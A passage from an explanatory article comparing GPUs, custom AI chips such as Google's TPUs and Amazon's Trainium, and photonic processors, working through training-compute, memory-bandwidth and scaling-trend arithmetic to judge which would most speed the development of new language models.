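# Photonic processors, custom AI chips and GPU scaling: which will speed up the creation of new language models

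## How a language model is made, and what the chips do

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Its weights, or parameters, store what it has learnt as billions of numbers arranged in large matrices. Running the model involves multiplying data by these matrices, layer after layer, while training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Most of the computation in both is matrix multiplication, a very long series of multiplications each followed by an addition.

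Developers have improved language models largely by training bigger ones on more text with more chips, mostly GPUs. Makers of custom digital chips and of processors that calculate with light promise faster progress. Whether they succeed depends on which part of the work takes the most time.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a programmable chip with thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. Data-centre GPUs also have dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) estimate that GPUs account for roughly 80% of AI chip revenue, and attribute much of that share to the maturity of NVIDIA's software.

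An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) gives up some of that programmability to do a narrower set of operations more efficiently. The best-known example is Google's TPU (tensor processing unit), which Google has used to train its Gemini models.

A photonic processor uses light to do arithmetic, mainly matrix multiplication. In most designs, ordinary electronics still store the weights, and the data must be converted from electrical signals to light and back. Patel and Singh call the technology promising but not yet ready for production at the scale of the largest models.

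A photonic interconnect carries data between electronic chips over optical links. It shares components such as lasers and modulators with a photonic processor, but does no arithmetic.

### From small experiments to release

Developers start work on a large model by training small ones. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted curves to results from models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text, and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as the compute budget grows. With such curves, a developer can choose the model size and amount of text for a large run before paying for it. This stage consists of many short jobs on modest numbers of chips, with code that changes from one job to the next, so ease of programming probably matters as much as speed. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues,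 2025), an online textbook from Google DeepMind, says that promising designs routinely fail because they run inefficiently at scale, or because nobody puts in the work to make them run well.

Pre-training comes next. The model predicts each token in a text of trillions of tokens, and its weights are adjusted slightly after every batch. Hundreds or thousands of chips share this job and must exchange results at every step, so its speed depends on both how fast the chips calculate and how fast data moves between them. Shorter training stages on selected data and on long documents usually follow.

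Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, and preference training uses pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, known as rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The hardware therefore has two jobs at once. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the resources behind the open Olmo 3 models, separates them into a generator, which runs the model in the ordinary way to produce rollouts, and a trainer, which computes the updates.

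Few developers publish a calendar of all this. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report does, for a model with 32 billion parameters:

| Stage | NVIDIA H100 GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens | 512, later 1,024 | about 44.5 days |
| Mid-training, two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens | 512 per run | about 1.5 days |
| Extension to long texts | 1,024 | about 1 day |
| Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | varying | about 9 days |

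That makes 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the model. Some of that time was lost because the cluster was unstable. A sweep of preference-training runs that needed 18 hours of computing took several days, and reinforcement learning lost at least one of its roughly five days. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and got a better model, Olmo 3.1, with no new pre-training.

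The calendar also leaves out the time spent generating synthetic training data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports about 4.9 million GPU-hours of this work for the Olmo 3 family, on AMD's MI250X chips. The 56 days on 1,024 H100s come to at most 1.4 million GPU-hours. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the chips differ and the larger figure covers more than one model. Still, much of the machine time that goes into a new model is evidently spent running older ones.

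Before release, models are benchmarked, and the most capable are also tested for dangerous behaviour. For these tests, the chips again run the model. People do the rest, designing the tests and judging the results, and no chip directly shortens that work.

### Counting the arithmetic of training

The usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the total in FLOP (floating-point operations, single additions or multiplications). The 6 has a simple origin, which *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the DeepMind textbook, derives. On the way forward through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. On the way back, training needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one to find how the weights should change and one to pass the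 error on to the layer before. That adds 4. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and it holds up well. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 6ND gives the same figure.

The rule leaves out the arithmetic for attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. This arithmetic grows with the length of the text, but in a model whose internal vectors have about 8,000 entries, it matches all the other matrix arithmetic only when texts reach about 64,000 tokens. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count for the Llama 2 models, which is 12 to 20% higher than 6ND. The rule needs a more important adjustment for mixture-of-experts models. Each token passes through only a few of their many parallel blocks, so N should be the number of parameters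 active per token, which can be a small part of the total.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Ten thousand of these chips, running at 40% of their peak, deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and finish in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, another chapter of the textbook, does the same calculation for 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips, each with slightly less than half the H100's peak speed, and gets 44 days.

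The 40% is utilisation, the fraction of peak arithmetic that a run achieves, and it affects the answer as much as the chip does. NVIDIA's own benchmark of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model shows utilisation of about 62% at 16-bit precision and 40% at 8-bit precision. The lower precision doubles the chip's peak, but it cut the time to train on a trillion tokens with 128 H100s only by a factor of 1.3, from 8.5 days to 6.6. For Olmo 3, dividing 6ND by the GPU time in the table gives a rate of roughly 30% of peak, including interruptions.

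Developers usually use so many chips to finish sooner, not because they need the memory. By the textbook's estimate, the 70-billion-parameter run needs 21.6 terabytes, nearly all of it for intermediate results saved for the backward pass. 225 TPUs could hold that, but they would take 1,752 days to finish. However, the more chips share a batch of text, the less arithmetic each does between exchanges of data. With 8,960 chips, each has about 468 tokens per step. Under the simplest way of dividing the model, the network limits the speed unless each chip has at least about 850. Combining two methods of division removes that limit. Without this combination, faster arithmetic in each chip would not have shortened the run.

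### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A finished model works in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, with a full pass through the network for each, because each token depends on the one before.

To avoid reprocessing the whole text at each step, the server saves two vectors per token, a key and a value, for each of several "heads" in every layer. This store is the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

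2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

For Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, this comes to about 160 kilobytes per token at one byte per number. *How To Scale Your Model* gives a total of 5.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 32,000 tokens. The 405-billion-parameter version generates about 500 kilobytes per token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026).

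Prefill and decode both need roughly 2N FLOP per token, but they differ in how often the chip can reuse a weight after fetching it from memory. Prefill multiplies matrices by matrices, so the chip uses each fetched weight for every token of the prompt, while decode for a single user multiplies matrices by a vector and uses each fetched weight for only one token. The difference is large enough that data centres commonly run the two phases on separate machines, as *HyPAIC* (2026) notes.

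### The roofline

Engineers put this contrast into a formula, the roofline bound. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of slides from a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, gives it as

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a task performs per byte moved to or from memory. Multiplying it by the chip's memory bandwidth gives the most FLOP per second that the memory can support. The task is compute-bound when the chip's peak FLOP per second is below that limit and memory-bound when it is above.

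For the H100, *All About Rooflines*, also from the DeepMind textbook, divides 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and gets a crossover near 300 FLOP per byte. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used for two FLOP per token, so the intensity of the large matrix multiplications is about equal to the number of tokens the chip processes together. Training processes enough tokens together to exceed the crossover, and so does reading a prompt of a few hundred tokens. Decode for one user has an intensity of about 1, so it can use only about 1/300 of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

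Suppose that the 70-billion-parameter model keeps each weight in one byte, so that its weights take up 70 gigabytes. NVIDIA's B200, a newer GPU, reads memory at 8 terabytes per second. Each token requires one full read of the weights:

8,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 114 tokens per second

Faster arithmetic would not raise that figure. Each token requires 140 billion FLOP, which would take the B200 about 0.06 milliseconds at its 16-bit peak, while reading the weights takes 8.75 milliseconds. A 2,000-token prompt could in principle be processed in an eighth of a second, but a 2,000-token answer needs at least 17 seconds. A long conversation lowers the cap slightly because the chip must also read the KV cache. With 5.3 gigabytes of cache, the cap falls to 106 tokens per second.

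All the ways around the cap change the bytes or the bandwidth. A server can split the weights over several chips that read in parallel, or store them at lower precision. It can have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass (speculative decoding). Most importantly, it can serve many users at once, so that they share each read of the weights. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this shared read to one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. The caches reduce the benefit somewhat, because each user has a separate one and the chip must read them all.

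*All About Transformer Inference*, the textbook's chapter on running models, calculates theoretical speed limits for Llama 2 13B on eight small TPUs. One user could get at most 200 tokens per second. A batch of eight users would get 659 in total, or about 82 each, and a somewhat larger batch would fill the memory with caches. With a cache a fifth of the size, the same chips could serve 64 users and produce 3,757 tokens per second in total. A change in the model's design can therefore increase throughput more than a new generation of hardware does. The example also shows that a figure in tokens per second is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per user or per machine.

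Moving data takes energy as well as time. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory, compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation on the chip. These figures come from estimates by the computer engineer Mark Horowitz for a manufacturing process several generations old, so only their order of magnitude is reliable. At those rates, reading 70 gigabytes would use 11 to 23 joules per token, and the arithmetic would use less than one. Reducing the energy needed for multiplication, with light or by any other means, therefore lowers only the smaller amount unless the design also reduces memory accesses.

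### Amdahl's law

When a new device speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the gain. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the effect. If a share f of the original time becomes k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

With f at 90% and k at 100, the whole job runs 9.2 times faster. With an infinitely fast device it would run 10 times faster and no more. (The law assumes that the parts run one after another. In decode, arithmetic and memory reads overlap, and there the gain from faster arithmetic is nil.)

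*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) shows that Amdahl's law applies to memory too. Chen timed decode for a single user on four NVIDIA GPUs, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen-2.5-7B on the L4, the minimum time to read the weights and cache made up 81% of each step. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth. Amdahl's law with f = 0.81 and k = 11 predicts a speed-up of 3.8, and Chen's timings give about 4.2. Each step took 14.8 milliseconds on the H100, although the memory reads need only 4.

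Chen attributes the gap to the time the host processor takes to launch each small piece of work on the GPU. The evidence is partial. Launching all the pieces together made the H100 1.26 times faster and the L4 only 1.03 times faster, which fits the explanation, but the H100 still took nearly three times the minimum time set by its memory. Software mattered as much on the cheaper L4. Chen tried three packages that store the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which should make decode nearly four times faster, but the measured speedups were 1.05, 1.4 and 3.6 times. The tests used a standard research setup, and commercial servers for large batches already launch work in bulk, so the exact figures will not carry over to them.

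The same formula applies to making a model. Pre-training and the two short stages after it took 47 of Olmo 3's 56 days. Hardware that did this work ten times faster would have made the whole process 4.1 times faster, and infinitely fast hardware would have made it 6.2 times faster. Both figures overstate the speedup, because the 56 days don't include the earlier small experiments and data preparation.

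### Three meanings of "faster"

A claim that a chip will make language models "faster" can mean three things. The first is that answers come quicker or cheaper, measured in tokens per second for one user or the cost of a million tokens. Memory bandwidth usually determines both. The second is that a training run of a given size takes fewer days, which depends on arithmetic speed, utilisation and the links between chips. The third is that a better model arrives sooner, which also depends on the time spent on experiments, data, failed runs and tests.

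Success on one of these carries over only partly to the others. Faster decode, which gives users quicker answers, also helps with training because it produces rollouts and synthetic data. For Olmo 3, the time saved would have been small. Reinforcement learning took about five of the 56 days, so a chip that doubled decode speed but changed nothing else would have saved at most two and a half days. A developer that relies more on reinforcement learning would save more.

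Being able to train faster does not necessarily lead to an earlier release either. With chips that are twice as fast, the developer in the 18-day example can finish in nine days, or it can train for the same 18 days and use twice the compute. If parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, the second option produces a model with about 99 billion parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens. That model should be better than the original, but it would be ready on the same date.

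## The case for continued scaling on GPUs

As chips have improved, developers have mostly used them to train with more compute rather than to finish sooner. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and chips, finds that training runs for leading language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020.

The case for GPUs is that each generation does more work per dollar, developers keep buying more of them, and researchers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of arithmetic. Because GPUs are programmable, these new methods usually run on chips that developers already own. A rival chip therefore has to beat the GPUs on sale when it launches, which will be better than those on sale when its design began.

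### Where the growth in compute came from

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. For leading AI models since 2018, where growth was slightly slower at 4.2 times a year, Epoch AI measured three factors separately:

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | 1.41 times | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
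| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 33% |

The factors multiply, so each one's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three. (Their product is 3.6, somewhat below 4.2, because data on one factor or another are missing for some models.) Over five years, these rates give

5.6 (better chips) × 13.8 (more chips) × 8.4 (longer runs) ≈ 650

Better use of each chip added little. Utilisation rose by perhaps 10% a year, on data from only 22 models.

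There is a limit to how long a training run is worth making, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Beyond that limit, a shorter run that starts later gives a better result. Epoch AI estimates the limit at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, the other two factors would give growth of only 2.4 times a year.

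Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, looked at the machines instead of the runs. They fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the ten most powerful in the world when they opened. From 2019 to 2025, the computing power of such systems grew 2.5 times a year:

1.6 (number of chips) × 1.6 (performance per chip) ≈ 2.5

Counted this way, better chips account for half of the growth. But better chips also cost more. The hardware cost of these systems, adjusted for inflation, grew 1.9 times a year, which gives a second breakdown:

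1.9 (spending) × 1.3 (performance per dollar) ≈ 2.5

About 70% of the growth now comes from higher spending. The second breakdown is rougher, because the cost estimate for a single system can be wrong by a factor of three.

Newer data on chip sales are more favorable. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each value, so switching to lower precision does not by itself raise a chip's score. Over those three years, quarterly spending on the chips in the dataset rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion in constant dollars, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. The computing power sold per quarter therefore grew about 40-fold, and three quarters of that growth came from spending.

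The split between spending and better chips depends heavily on the starting date. From early 2024 to late 2025, spending rose 2.7-fold and performance per dollar 2.5-fold, so better chips contributed almost half. That period overstates their contribution because it includes one complete change of chip generation. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips replaced its Hopper chips.

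According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading developers have expanded faster than the industry. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in each of 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold a year. More efficient hardware would account for the remaining factor of 1.3. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

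Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends of 2019 to 2025 held until 2030, the largest system would contain two million chips and cost $200 billion. Shortages of power, memory, factory capacity or money could prevent that. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, in June 2026 the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow within months. Most of the scaling so far has come from higher spending, so the case for GPUs depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it at least as much as on engineering.

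### From Hopper to Rubin

NVIDIA introduced the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, in 2022. Blackwell followed in late 2024, and an improved version, the GB300, in 2025. Rubin is the newest generation.

Most of the arithmetic in these chips takes place in tensor cores. While an ordinary GPU core needs a separate instruction for each multiplication and addition, a tensor core multiplies two small matrices at once, which for 4 × 4 matrices means 64 multiplications with their additions. The chip therefore spends much less time and energy handling instructions.

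AI ASICs are also built around a fixed circuit for matrix multiplication. To decide what counts as an AI chip, Pilz and colleagues looked for low-precision arithmetic, dedicated matrix units and high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs have all three. GPUs have thus adopted much of the ASIC's specialisation, so a narrower chip can now save mainly on the flexible parts around the matrix units.

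Each generation has lowered the precision of arithmetic for neural networks, with Hopper adding 8-bit and Blackwell adding 4-bit. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak speed and halves the memory the weights occupy. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, which is too coarse for a whole matrix, so NVIDIA's NVFP4 format gives every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor. Each number then takes 4.5 bits on average.

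Headline figures combine the gain from using fewer bits with other improvements. NVIDIA says Rubin will do 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in NVFP4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. That is 50 times the H100's peak on 16-bit numbers, but a factor of four comes from using a quarter of the bits. The remaining factor of 12.5 is still large for four years' work, though part of it comes from joining two big pieces of silicon and selling them as one chip.

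Developers also need time to make new number formats work. In past cycles, the formats took three to four years to spread, according to Epoch AI. The speedup in training can also be much smaller than the increase in peak speed. For example, the 8-bit run on H100s finished only 1.3 times faster than the 16-bit one.

Memory matters more for writing answers. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, while the B200 has up to 192 gigabytes and reads it more than twice as fast. For one user of a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights, the faster reading raises the maximum speed from 48 tokens per second to 114. In the 4-bit NVFP4 format, the weights shrink to about 39 gigabytes and the B200's maximum rises to about 200 tokens per second. Higher bandwidth contributes a factor of 2.4 to the total gain, and lower precision contributes a factor of 1.8.

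The unit NVIDIA sells has also grown. Hopper servers typically join eight GPUs by fast links. The NVL72 joins 72 in one rack, so a model can be spread over many more chips without waiting for a slower network. With GB300 chips, the rack holds about 20 terabytes of HBM, nearly as much as the DeepMind textbook's 70-billion-parameter training run needed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips at the end of 2025, together about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

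NVIDIA claims that all these changes combined give the GB300 rack up to 50 times more throughput per megawatt than Hopper and a cost per token 35 times lower, IT-Online reports. Those are best cases, and they include improvements in software. A broader measure shows a smaller gain. In its November 2026 figures, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute served about 1.8 times as much work. That average includes old chips, so it is a better guide to what developers actually have.

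New GPU generations reach developers quickly. Hopper's H100 and H200 fell from 72% of spending on AI chips in early 2024 to 1% at the end of 2025. NVIDIA has begun to ship Rubin, a newer generation, but had recorded no sales of it by the end of July 2026.

### What programmability is worth

A new chip takes years to design, and training methods change much faster. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Training them relies heavily on reinforcement learning, which constantly switches between generating rollouts and updating weights. The H100 GPU was designed well before that shift, but its owners could adopt the new method by changing their code. The Olmo 3 team used H100s for everything from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

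The ways people use models change too. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, built a test around the long, many-step conversations of AI agents. These conversations fill the HBM with cached keys and values, so the server has to move some of them to ordinary memory or disks and fetch them back in time. Several competing software packages do this. The firm's older tests used single questions of fixed length, and their results mostly reflected the chip and its basic routines. Results in the new test depend much more on software that people are still rewriting.

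CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, gives the company its advantage. Researchers can usually run an untested idea on a GPU the same day because CUDA already has compilers, libraries and years of other people's code. This speed helps most with the small experiments before a big training run.

Nobody has measured precisely what NVIDIA's software advantage is worth, but Epoch AI's chip data allow a rough estimate. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought 2.3 times as much performance in a GB300 as in an H100, and 5.9 times as much in Google's TPU v6e, yet at least 80% of the spending went to NVIDIA. The 2.5-fold gap between the GB300 and the TPU is too high an estimate of the software's value, because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while NVIDIA's customers also pay its profit margin. Outsiders also couldn't buy TPUs at all until recently, so part of NVIDIA's share reflects a lack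 of alternatives rather than a preference for CUDA.

### What scaling has delivered

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so models can still be compared after individual tests become too easy. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A gain of a given number of points is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

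| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

The last value comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The others come from Epoch AI's trend data, which show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. When the index started, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. If that relation still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year.

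Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) ranks them in the same two places on a different index, with GPT-6.2 Astra five points above the September version. High scores don't guarantee useful work, though. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave both models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and neither met the organisation's standard for an employee. Developers can also tune their models to benchmarks, and then the index overstates what the models can do.

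GPUs do not account for all of the rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro each led the index for a time, and Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. The timing also weakens the case that better chips drove the rise. According to Epoch AI, progress on the index became about 90% faster around April 2024, in a period when price-performance was nearly flat. By then, developers had many more H100s and were starting to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The record is therefore stronger evidence for scaling in general, and for new methods on existing chips, than for any one type of chip.

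### Better methods on the same chips

Improvements in algorithms are hard to measure separately, and estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used historical prices for running benchmarks and found that a given level of performance becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. Over a similar period, chips became about 1.5 times cheaper each year per unit of computing performance. Dividing out the chip improvement leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 a year, which combines the effects of better algorithms, better serving software and thinner profit margins. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

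GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model of November 2026, matches September's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index at about 15% of the cost per task. This example falls within even the narrower range. The costs are based on customer prices, so some of the difference may reflect pricing decisions.

All of this concerns the cost of running models. For training, two models from 2024 give an idea of the possible size of the effect. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it scores 129 on the ECI. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and had 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took

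6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about a twelfth of Llama's compute. It scores 133. Both companies used NVIDIA chips of the Hopper generation. One pair of models can't establish a yearly rate, and the margins of error of the two scores overlap. Still, a twelvefold saving is more than two generations of GPUs have delivered per dollar.

Such savings help any hardware that can run the new method. They give GPUs an advantage only to the extent that other chips support the method later or run it poorly.

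### Did GPT-5 break the pattern?

GPT-5 is a counterexample. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that each earlier GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. The next step would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Instead, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025 to a lukewarm reception. Yet GPT-5, released less than six months later, scored 12 points higher on the ECI.

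The data give little support to the view that large pre-training runs had stopped yielding worthwhile gains. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimated the effect of pre-training compute on performance from Meta's Llama 3 family, whose eight text models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, performed at least as well as that relationship predicts. This is a blogger's extrapolation from one family of models to another, but it is consistent with the ECI, on which GPT-4.5 had the highest score of any model without reasoning at its release.

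Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training a smaller model with reinforcement learning had become a cheaper way to improve performance than enlarging the pre-training run. OpenAI probably still used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than it did for GPT-4.5, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learnt to scale up post-training.

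That rebuts the claim that more compute no longer helps, but the largest run does not always produce the best model. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and scored 147. GPT-5 scored 150 a month later.

The shift also changes which hardware would help most, since rollouts depend much more on memory bandwidth than pre-training does. GPUs can do both, so their owners could make the change easily. But the more of its budget a developer spends on rollouts, the more it could gain from a faster chip built only for them.

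## The case for custom digital chips

GPU buyers pay for circuits that language models hardly use, and for NVIDIA's profit margin. A custom chip (ASIC) can save some of both. It may do more work per watt because it omits circuits that matrix multiplication doesn't need, or it may just cost less. Only the extra work per watt is a technical advantage, but published comparisons often combine it with the difference in price.

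### How a systolic array multiplies

Most AI ASICs multiply matrices in a systolic array, a grid of small cells through which numbers move in step. Each cell holds one weight. At every step it multiplies the input arriving from the left by that weight, adds the sum arriving from above, and passes the input right and the new sum down.

For example, suppose a layer has weights 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and receives two tokens with the vectors (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first token should give 5×1 + 6×3 = 23 and 5×2 + 6×4 = 34, and the second 31 and 46. A 2 × 2 array loads the four weights once. The first number of each token enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one step later, when the sum from the top row arrives.

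| Step | Cell with weight 1 | Cell with weight 2 | Cell with weight 3 | Cell with weight 4 | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | | | | |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = 23 | | 23 |
| 3 | | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = 31 | 10 + 6×4 = 34 | 31, 34 |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8×4 = 46 | 46 |

A processor that did these eight multiplications one at a time would need an instruction for each. Each time, it would also read a weight, an input and a running sum, then write the new sum, for a total of 24 reads and 8 writes. The array reads four weights and four inputs and writes four results. A 256 × 256 array, the size in recent TPUs, reads each input once and uses it in 256 multiplications. The newsletter Forward Future points out that the cells accept data but not instructions, so they need no instruction cache and almost no data cache.

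The saving is smaller compared with a GPU, whose tensor cores already use one instruction for many multiplications. The array's cells are also idle for part of each product. In the example, the four cells could have done 16 multiplications in four steps but did eight. An n × n array needs m + 2n − 2 steps to process m tokens, so a 256 × 256 array is busy 94% of the time with 8,192 tokens but less than 1% of the time with one. Chips recover part of this loss by starting the next product before the previous one has finished.

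Matrices that don't divide evenly into a chip's computing array also waste capacity. A matrix 300 columns wide needs two passes through a 256-column array and fills only 59% of the columns available in those passes. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a SemiAnalysis analysis, lists TPUs and Amazon's Trainium among the chips that need large batches or exactly divisible dimensions to avoid this waste.

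None of this helps much with decode for a single user, where the chip spends most of its time waiting for weights to load from memory. An ASIC can improve on a GPU there only with faster memory or shorter delays.

### Google's TPUs

Google began using its first TPU in 2015. In April 2026, it announced an eighth generation with two designs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference (running a finished model), though both chips can do either job. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, explains that chip designers must guess years ahead what customers will need, and that Google had expected demand for inference to rise.

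The first three rows below come from Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. The last two rows apply the roofline to those figures.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | NVIDIA Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) | 12.6 | 10.1 | 35 |
| HBM | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
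| Crossover to compute-bound (FLOP per byte) | 1,930 | 1,170 | 1,590 |
| Most tokens per second for one user, 70 GB of weights | 93 | 123 | 314 |

Rubin's figure of 35 is for training, while its headline figure of 50 is for inference. The 8i does less arithmetic than the 8t and reads memory faster, so it needs fewer simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy. It also has three times as much on-chip memory. But the two chips differ only modestly, since the 8i has just a third more bandwidth, and a single Rubin chip beats both by a wide margin. Google gave the 8t 11.5% less bandwidth than its predecessor, Ironwood, apparently to save money. This has little effect on training, which is limited mostly by arithmetic speed.

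Google makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. A "superpod" links 9,600 of the 8t chips, while NVIDIA's fastest links join at most 576 GPUs. Google says the new pod has nearly three times the computing power of a pod from the previous generation, Ironwood. Part of that gain seems to come from lower precision, since the new pod's 121 × 10¹⁸ operations per second are for 4-bit numbers and the 42.5 × 10¹⁸ that Google gave for an Ironwood pod are for 8-bit numbers.

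*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more chips in November and reported nearly 100 TPU customers, some of whom install the chips in their own data centres.

### Trainium, Maia and MTIA

Amazon's Trainium also has systolic arrays, and Amazon sells it for both training and inference. In October 2025, the company opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips built for Anthropic. Amazon released Trainium3 in December.

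Microsoft and Meta have made less progress. Microsoft announced the Maia 200, an inference chip, in January 2026 and claimed 30% more performance per dollar than its newest existing hardware. Meta first designed its MTIA chips for ranking posts and advertisements, and turned to generative models later. In August, Shan and colleagues judged that neither company's programme had made a successful start, despite years of work. Both companies have plenty of money and are eager to pay NVIDIA less, so a lower price per chip is evidently not enough to make an ASIC succeed.

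### Cerebras and Groq

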